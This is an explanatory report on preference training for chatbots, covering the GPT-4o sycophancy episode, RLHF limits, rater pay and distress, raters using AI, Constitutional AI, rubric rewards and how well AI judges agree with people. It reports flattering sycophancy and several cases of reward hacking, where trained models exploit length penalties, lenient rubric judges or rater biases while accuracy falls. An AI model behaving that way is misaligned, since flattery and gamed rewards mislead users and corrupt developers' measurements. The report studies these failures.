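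The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

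Automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but its measures included thumbs ratings, so users who liked being flattered could influence both the training and the test of whether it had worked. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it because of the positive results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

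This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. It therefore suggests that the ratings probably contributed, but doesn't prove that they were the cause. Thumbs ratings also differ from paid raters' judgements because the person giving the rating is the one being flattered.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing even when the numbers look good.

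### Repairable and fundamental limits

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF tractable if better methods could largely fix it, and fundamental if it needs something other than RLHF. The tractable problems include careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters, raters' own harmful biases and raters seeing only part of what happened. A developer can give raters more time, hire different people or add a second camera.

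One fundamental problem is that some tasks are too hard for people to judge, even with complete information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite the raters in OpenAI's critique experiments, who had no time limit but still missed more than half of the serious errors in summaries. Another is that people can be misled. Because the reward measures raters' approval rather than the quality of the answer, training favours answers that win approval they don't deserve. Casper and colleagues also consider the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental, because budgets are always limited.

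They describe the boundary as soft, and the errors in this section fall on both sides of it. Hiding a model's name easily removes one source of expectation bias. Raters in the reading experiment might have given far fewer false approvals if they had had time to read the passage. But more time wouldn't help raters who lack the knowledge to see an argument's flaws, and better chatbots will presumably produce more arguments with flaws that raters can't see.

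### How well do the remedies work?

Better instructions are the easiest remedy. Hosking and colleagues think that precise definitions, several examples and trained raters could partly prevent first impressions from spreading to other judgements, but they didn't test this. Sharma and colleagues instead instructed the reward model, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. This reduced sycophancy somewhat. Without the instruction, when the reward model scored 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic, the reply it scored highest still endorsed about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, and the instructed reward model remained far from that.

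Expert raters have these biases too. Length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in *JudgmentBench*, and the people Wen's models misled had relevant experience. OpenAI's testers did notice something was wrong with GPT-4o, but that didn't help users until the company acted on it.

Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, so that an answer has to score well with all of them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with human preference data and found that it reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved why averaging is only a partial solution. It removes errors that differ between the reward models, and their upper bound on the loss from these errors halves each time the number of models quadruples. But if the models share a bias, as they will when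 they are trained on the choices of the same biased raters, adding more of them only brings the chatbot closer to what that bias rewards.

AI judges can have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems using rewards from several AI evaluators. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

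Correcting for length can work, as Qwen3-8B's steady answer length shows, but it can also make another error worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token. Its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a penalty on length also discourages caution, and reward models already favour confident answers.

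The length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in this test, although the researchers had reason to expect one. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so penalising length could favour the sycophantic ones.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in reward models and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating or worsening another. They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't establish this, because the side effects may appear only in the answers a chatbot learns to write. They advise developers to optimise at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measure length, confidence and sycophancy alongside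 accuracy. Even this test can rule out only the side effects the developer chooses to measure.

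## What does the work do to raters, and how does that reach the model?

Raters can share an error because they share working conditions. If a contract pays for five minutes per task however long it takes, thousands of people have the same reason to stop checking after five minutes. Pay, insecurity and distress matter for the raters' own sake, but they also affect the judgements that train the model.

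### Pay, and the hours without it

The most detailed figures on American raters come from the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members before sharing it more widely. The union has an interest in the results, and its press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), calls on data workers to join the fight for a say over their conditions. Because respondents chose to take part, conditions across the industry may be better than the percentages suggest.

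Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Part-time employees earned $14.60 an hour and full-time employees $21. Independent contractors earned $20.50, but in the United States they have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

Much of the work is unpaid. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when there were no tasks. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight unpaid earns $11.76 an hour overall. Just over half received no pay for qualifying tests, and 26% received none for training. One worker pointed out that a person can pass an unpaid test and then get no work.

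Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Almost a third had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. A former Outlier worker went three months without work after receiving a notice about "community guidelines", until a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no reason.

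Many respondents still wanted to keep these jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, especially if they had health problems or children to look after. About a third reported a disability. Eliza Partika, the journalist who described checking cover letters, told Nieman Lab that Outlier was an "incredibly helpful" source of income. Most of her projects paid $17–20 an hour, and she could work whenever she had time. But people who can't easily take another job are also in a weak position to refuse an upsetting task or complain about a timer.

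### Google's contractors at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, part of Hitachi, supplies raters for Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI-written search summaries. In 2025 the Guardian interviewed ten of its current and former employees. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces the account of one of them, Sawyer. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. She said the pressure had caused anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer offered no mental health support.

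That September, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Wired's sources were dismissed workers and current employees who spoke anonymously, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. GlobalLogic required a master's degree or PhD for its "super rater" programme, which employed many writers and teachers. AI News' *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) quotes Andrew Lauzon, who learned by email on 15 August that he had lost his job. When he asked why, the company cited a "ramp-down on the project".

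Workers said that raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned about $28–32 an hour and those hired through agencies earned $18–22, according to Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic gave no detailed public response.

At least two former contractors complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, that they had lost their jobs for organising and speaking up. An earlier complaint dates from February 2025. Levario, who led a team of super raters, told Fortune (*Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges*, 2025) that GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. The timing fits the workers'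 claim of retaliation but doesn't prove it, because projects of this kind also end for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Training a possible replacement

Specialists also have reason to feel uneasy about training AI to do their jobs. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) draws on project documents that describe contractors writing tasks based on their real work in many fields, including animal husbandry, flying and composing music. One contractor said, "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us".

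In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to do other people's. Some raters may be right about their own jobs, since internal GlobalLogic documents seen by Wired indicated that the company was using raters' judgements to automate rating.

Contracts can also change abruptly. In November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta was ending because of "project scope changes". Business Insider reported that Mercor soon offered them similar work at $16 an hour, down from $21.

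### Exposure to harmful text

Raters who teach a chatbot to avoid abuse, threats or encouragement of suicide have to read examples of them. Most of the American data workers could opt out of sensitive material or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign the consent form. A worker at the outsourcing company Telus described videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. A contractor said workers on one set of Google tasks had to ask a team leader before leaving a task that distressed them.

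Of the respondents, 62% said they had no mental health support at work, 22% had access to online therapy, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent with sensitive content.

*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, describes similar problems in South and Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Based on existing research and consultations, it reports anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among people who handle violent or abusive material. Non-disclosure agreements often stop these workers from reporting harm and make it hard for outsiders to measure.

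While training Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues asked raters after each task involving a rule about harm whether harmful language had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it. Raters said yes in 12 of 533 surveys after adversarial probing (2.3%), as did 13 of the 209 people who rated finished dialogues (6.2%). The figure was 62.3% in an earlier study of toxic text, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The Sparrow team found the difference surprising. They suggest that mixing harmful and harmless topics and letting people skip tasks may have helped, but they didn't test this.

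### Why 2.3% and 62.3% aren't comparable

The two percentages count different things. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) surveyed people about every 2 hours and 45 minutes and counted each person's most negative answer, so someone who reported harm once and felt fine every other time counted as harmed. The Sparrow figure for probing is a percentage of surveys, so the same person would contribute one survey reporting harm and the rest reporting none.

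If each survey independently had a 2.3% chance of recording harm, about 20% of people who answered ten surveys would report harm at least once. But the same few people would probably report it repeatedly, so the actual share would be smaller. The counting method can explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The raters also saw different material. In the toxicity study, the researchers deliberately included more of the text that an automatic tool had scored as toxic, up to a limit of 30%. Sparrow's raters often saw nothing harmful, and they could say so in their survey. In two pilot studies, 106 of 120 people said they hadn't encountered harmful language. If the proportion was the same in the main study, only about 62 of the 533 probing surveys came from people who had encountered it, and the 12 reports of harm would be about a fifth of those.

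Neither study measured how distressed raters were. In both, raters compared the work with similar work, so someone who found all such work upsetting could truthfully answer "about the same". People who left because of the material also couldn't answer later surveys.

Sparrow's raters could skip any task without penalty. In adversarial probing, they saw the rule before starting a conversation, but in the rating task they had to read the dialogue before deciding whether to continue, so skipping protected them less. Two people said they had skipped a conversation about sex because it made them uncomfortable. A warning about the topic would let people skip a dialogue before reading it, though one participant pointed out that even being asked to consider a task could be upsetting.

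Probing affected participants differently, because they had to write hostile messages themselves. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said". The team then updated the instructions to tell participants it understood that the conversations might not reflect their beliefs.

### Protecting raters leaves less data

The Sparrow team started with strict limits on how many examples it collected for each harm, and raised a limit only if raters didn't report that the work was affecting them. This is considerate, but it produces the fewest examples of the harms that upset raters most.

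Glaese and colleagues suggest this as one reason training didn't reduce violations of five rules. The table compares those five with two other rules on which raters also supplied little data. Each rule's violation count is its number of ratings multiplied by its violation rate.

| Rule against | Ratings | Violations (approximate) | One of the five that didn't improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 220 | Yes |
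| Legal advice | 1,022 | 80 | Yes |
| Insults | 562 | 80 | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 80 | Yes |
| Microaggressions | 515 | 50 | Yes |
| Threats | 517 | 50 | No |
| Sexual aggression | 284 | 40 | No |

The team's explanation is more plausible for legal advice if we count violations rather than ratings, because that rule had many ratings but few examples of the chatbot breaking it. However, the rules against threats and sexual aggression had even fewer such examples and aren't among the five. Those violations may be easier to recognise, so the reward model may need fewer examples of them. A shortage of data probably matters most for subtle harms such as microaggressions, where raters also agree less.

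The Sparrow team spared participants from writing some of the abuse by having a model write hostile messages. They asked Chinchilla for lists of questions to put to someone or to an AI, on themes including medicine, law and sex, and used them in training alongside conversations with people. But the reward model that scored Sparrow's replies still depended on human ratings, so any gaps in those ratings remained.

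### Settling for a passable answer

Raters who are paid by the task earn less per hour when they take more care. One Telus worker explained that if a task allowed five minutes and took ten, the company paid for five. At a rate of $15 an hour, a rater who takes ten minutes earns $1.25, or $7.50 an hour. This gives raters a financial incentive to accept the first judgement that looks defensible.

Developers have trouble detecting this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference has no single correct answer to check against, because raters can legitimately want different things. The quality of the finished chatbot doesn't help much either, because it reflects thousands of people's work and becomes apparent only later. To study how payment affects care, the paper models the rater as someone who looks at the contract and then decides how good a job to do.

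The damage depends on how raters cut corners. Suppose careful raters prefer the accurate reply about late fees, B, to the warmer one, A, 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts B ahead by 2.2 points. If 40% of the judgements are random instead, B still wins 74% of the time, and its lead shrinks to 1.0. But if hurried raters always pick the warmer reply, A overtakes B once they make up about 45% of the group.

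Raters who are unsure what their employer wants may also try to guess what a reviewer will accept. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that someone without it had marked down their work. Managers discouraged appeals, saying it was "a numbers game" and that more good work would raise the average. A rater in that position has little reason to defend an unusual judgement, even if it is correct.

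Pay can also bias raters toward a particular verdict. A former worker said that raters on one adversarial probing project at Outlier had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and were paid nothing if it didn't. A rater who is nearly out of time has a strong incentive to report a doubtful case as a violation. A reward model trained on those reports could learn to penalise harmless answers.

The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random also admitted to deliberately picking the worst reply to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. That doubt is reasonable, because if 1% of raters always reversed their real preference, B's share in the example would fall only from 90% to 89.2%. One person could do more damage in a specialist field where only a few people supply the judgements.

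### How many crowd workers use AI?

A rater who is short of time or confidence can also ask a chatbot. The available measurements of this come from online crowd workers who wrote summaries or answered surveys. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate how many had used AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for researchers. Two years later, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms.

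| Study | Platform and year of data | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries | Prolific, 2023 | 28–35% |
| Xu and Malkin, survey | Prolific, 2025 | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, survey | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | 84% |

The fall on Prolific doesn't show that AI use declined, because summarising a medical abstract is more tedious than giving an opinion about drones. The 84% figure is also uncertain. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every open question, or admitted using AI, but had no independent way to confirm that those people had used it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the accounts may have been coordinated.

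Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed an AI had written.

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In the Prolific summary task, asking workers directly and showing them the abstract as an image reduced estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. But workers who were asked directly also left out more essential information, even when they apparently wrote the summaries themselves. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

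### From a chatbot's opinion to a human label

Choosing between two replies takes only a click, so paid raters may be less tempted to use AI than people who have to write. Those who do are harder to catch, because most detection methods look for an AI's writing style, which a click doesn't reveal. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers help predict other people's. It can expose simple forms of cheating, but catching someone who looks at the task properly before deciding whether to cheat may require many items with verified answers.

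Raters who review an AI's suggestions can end up adopting its opinions, even when they are free to change the suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled subjective material, some of them with an AI's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident and moved their labels closer to the AI's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to test the AI, it appeared much more accurate than it did against unaided people's labels.

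For a developer paying for human preferences, this can defeat the purpose, because raters who consult the same chatbot will share its biases.

### Dismissals at OpenAI's suppliers

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had dismissed people for using AI. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two said colleagues had lost their work for this reason, and one of them said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted using AI and showed him what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and found no joy in the job.

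These accounts show that dismissals happened, but not how often. Cox invites raters to contact him in his articles, and people with a story to tell are more likely to do so. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told him that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes people only after confirming misuse.

It is difficult to confirm that someone used AI. The guide for contractors who review other people's work forbids AI-detection tools because they are unreliable, and tells reviewers to consider the overall pattern, including repetitive wording and very quick completion. Quick completion may be a misleading sign, however. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer than everyone else (a median of 607 seconds compared with 372), though the difference could have been chance. Many people may copy text to and from an AI tool without saving any time.

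Suppose 8% of raters use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 raters, reviewers would rightly suspect 64 and wrongly suspect 46. If all of these raters were dismissed, about two in five of them would be honest. The guide also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their use of AI, so an honest rater would have little chance to correct the mistake.

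## How much of the judging can AI judges, written rubrics or users take over?

The companies that supply raters dismiss people for asking a chatbot's opinion, but developers themselves use chatbots to judge answers on a much larger scale. A developer who does this openly can choose the model, write its instructions and compare its verdicts with people's. People still contribute by writing principles or lists of criteria for the AI judge to apply, instead of judging each answer themselves. Developers can also collect judgements from the chatbot's users, who cost nothing but are untrained and unscreened.

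### Principles instead of labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced Anthropic's human labels for harm with 16 written principles. Sparrow also had written rules, but its developers still paid people to judge whether answers followed them.

The researchers started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The chatbot answered, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. After four rounds of this, the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge compared them using a principle. Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

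The team used the probability that the judge gave to each answer as the label. This worked much better than recording only the judge's choice, because the reward model could learn which decisions were close. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% for nearly every pair, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points between the two answers' scores, and a label of 99% to a gap of 4.6.

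The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harm. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, or 43% of the total, and had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never gave evasive refusals. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because raters had supplied the human labels under older instructions that tended to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained the problem. Principles still have a practical advantage, because a developer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence instead of buying tens of thousands of new labels.

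AI feedback didn't prevent over-optimisation. With too much training, the chatbot became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage this. They had chosen the principles informally for research, and thought a wider group should eventually revise them.

### Criteria written for each task

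General principles don't help much when a medical answer depends on one drug interaction. For such questions, experts can write a rubric for each prompt. The best-known collection is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about 185 criteria per physician. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and that a person or a model marks whether an answer meets it.

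Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward for training. One of their formulas is a weighted average:

reward = (w_1 × c_1 + … + w_k × c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here w_1 to w_k are the weights of the k criteria. Each c is 1 if the AI judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

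A tenancy lawyer might write four criteria for judging replies to a tenant who will pay the rent a week late. In the table, reply B is accurate but stiff. Reply C provides a short message to the landlord, then asks where the tenant lives and what the agreement says before discussing fees. Reply D is two pages long and cites a law that doesn't exist.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
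|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a message saying the rent will be a week late | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that late fees depend on the agreement and local law | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the date of payment in the message | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids saying that landlords can never charge a late fee | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 2.9/2.9 = 1.00 |

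Reply B's score is reasonable. Reply C may be the most useful of the three, because the tenant hasn't given the facts that determine the legal answer, but it gets the lowest score. Reply D gets full marks because the lawyer didn't think to forbid invented laws.

Gunjal and colleagues had the chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the 16. If a developer trains on 4,000 conversations, with 16 answers to each and 11 criteria per answer, a single pass requires about 700,000 verdicts. Few developers could pay physicians for that many, but an expert has to write a rubric only once, however many answers it will score.

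AI can also write the criteria. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back from training, a chatbot trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. One trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the AI writing them had seen a reference answer to each prompt, and 32.0% if it hadn't. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that human guidance matters, even when it comes as an example answer instead of a list of criteria.

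Rubrics and example answers can conflict, however. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics, reports that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on HealthBench's own expert-written rubrics. The writers may have left out important points, or the rubrics may give points for more detail than a good answer needs.

Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the result. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that still reaches the right answer.

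### How training exploits rubrics

Gunjal's experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, both to judge answers during training and to score the finished chatbots. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues show why this is risky in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained chatbots on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the judge's verdicts.

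They looked at criteria that the judge used in training had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three checking models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Weaker and stronger judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for a statement that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer on the right topic without checking the exact claim. A lenient judge might decide that reply C's question about the agreement implies that fees depend on it, which would raise the reply's score from 0.66 to 0.90.

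A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the chatbot was trained with the stronger judge, the three checking models preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts if they had the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the answers' completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but their factual correctness fell by 0.85 and their conciseness by 2.91.

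A likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to whether an answer included something, and only 8.6% to whether its claims were true or it avoided something. Experts can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead or waste the reader's time. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would solve the problem. They also compared the checking models with human experts only on individual criteria, so the finding that the answers became worse overall still depends on AI judges.

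### Choices from users

Users know what they meant to ask and often know the subject better than a paid rater. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. But users don't have to read both, and a company can't test them with questions that have known answers.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones should choose each about half the time:

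P(picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. If μ is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 70% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of (0.70 − 0.50)/(0.74 − 0.50), or 0.83. For a user who picks it 54% of the time, the estimate is 0.17.

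Over 50 comparisons, chance typically shifts a user's rate by about seven percentage points, enough to move the estimate of attentiveness by 0.29. The method therefore estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and combines that with each person's record. It also needs a value for μ, because a careful user comparing two similar models can produce the same record as a careless user comparing two very different ones. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, so the method still needs some trusted raters.

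In simulations with 400 users who made 50 choices each, Cai and Li kept the data from the 80% who seemed most attentive. The trained chatbot's win rate against its starting version rose from 58% to 64% in one test and from 67% to 68% in another. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then chose in the same proportions.

These simulated users all had the same preferences, taken from one reward model, and differed only in how often they chose at random. A real user who reads carefully and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter might discard their choices. The filter would also keep the choices of an attentive user who enjoys being flattered, so it wouldn't prevent the kind of sycophancy seen in GPT-4o.

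### How closely AI judges match people

HealthBench provides some of the best evidence for AI judges. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians marked whether answers met shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of verdicts were "met", two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 35% of the time, which puts Krippendorff's alpha a little under 0.4.

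OpenAI's AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.709. F1 combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge finds, and macro F1 averages this score with the same score for "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, scored 0.698 against physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other.

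The AI judges matched a standard that is itself quite low. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Better prompts might therefore make both physicians and AI judges more consistent, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

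AI can also judge better than people who lack the necessary expertise. *Rubricon* compared the judgments of non-experts and GPT-5 mini with those of experts on 367 criteria for professional work. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.28 for the non-experts and 0.46 for the model.

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), Globerson, Keeling and colleagues at Google used AI to grade people's work. Two education specialists rated how well participants resolved conflicts and managed projects in group chats. The specialists' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, and Gemini agreed with them about as well. On a creativity task, Gemini's total scores for 180 students' submissions correlated with the experts' at 0.88. But people had done a lot of judging before the AI could take over. The team had fitted the group-chat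 scores to human ratings, and had used 100 other submissions to improve the creativity rubric and Gemini's instructions.

### Comparing a judge with pooled ratings

The usual test of an AI judge compares its ratings with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings. Pooling removes some of the errors in those ratings, so the judge can look better than a person if people are compared only with each other. Suppose each person's rating is the true quality plus an independent error, and the errors vary as much as the true quality does. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50, but one person's rating correlates at 0.65 with the average of six others. An AI judge with independent errors of the same size would also correlate at 0.65 with that average, and would wrongly seem more accurate than a person if its 0.65 were compared with the 0.50 between two people.

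*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each person with the pooled ratings of the rest. In one of its three datasets, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained why they had changed code. On the half of the notes where people disagreed most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, while the raters had only 0.40 with each other. When each rater was compared with the others' pooled ratings, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could have been due to chance.

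Selecting items on which people disagree also gives an AI judge a false advantage. If a researcher picks summaries because two raters disagreed about them, those two will show poor agreement, and a third person whose ratings played no part in the selection will seem more reliable. A study by He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. On disputed summaries of code, that person's lead over the other raters was 0.48 for Java programs and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

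| What the judge assessed | People | AI judge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether health answers met criteria (*MeditronFO*) | 0.67 | 0.70 | Macro F1 |
| Whether professional work met criteria (*Rubricon*) | 0.28 (non-experts) | 0.46 | Kappa |
| How well notes explained why code changed (He and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.75 | Alpha |
| How well notes described what changed (He and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.41 | Alpha |
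| How well summaries covered Java code (He and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.58 | Alpha |
| How readable code was (He and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.28 | Alpha |

The AI judges did best on yes-or-no questions about specific criteria and mostly worse on graded quality scores. The two groups of studies also used different models and subjects, so the type of question may not explain the difference. Stronger models didn't consistently close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.54 on what had changed, above GPT-4's 0.41, but 0.60 on why, below GPT-4's 0.75.

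### When AI judges agree with each other

Developers who use several AI judges may treat disagreement between them as a sign of an unclear rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting the disputed parts would help. They split the instructions for three existing tests into 75 short criteria and had five models from three companies apply them. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, using examples of those disagreements. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria chosen at random.

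On summaries of news articles, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the judges' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, by 0.069, while rewriting random criteria had very little effect. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't measurably change: the difference in Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two judges rank items, was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a test of casual conversation, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

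Rewriting a criterion to make it easier to apply can move it further from what people care about. If judges disagree about whether a message to a landlord is warm, an editor might replace "is warm" with "thanks the landlord". The judges will then agree, but they will also pass a cold message that contains the word "thanks".

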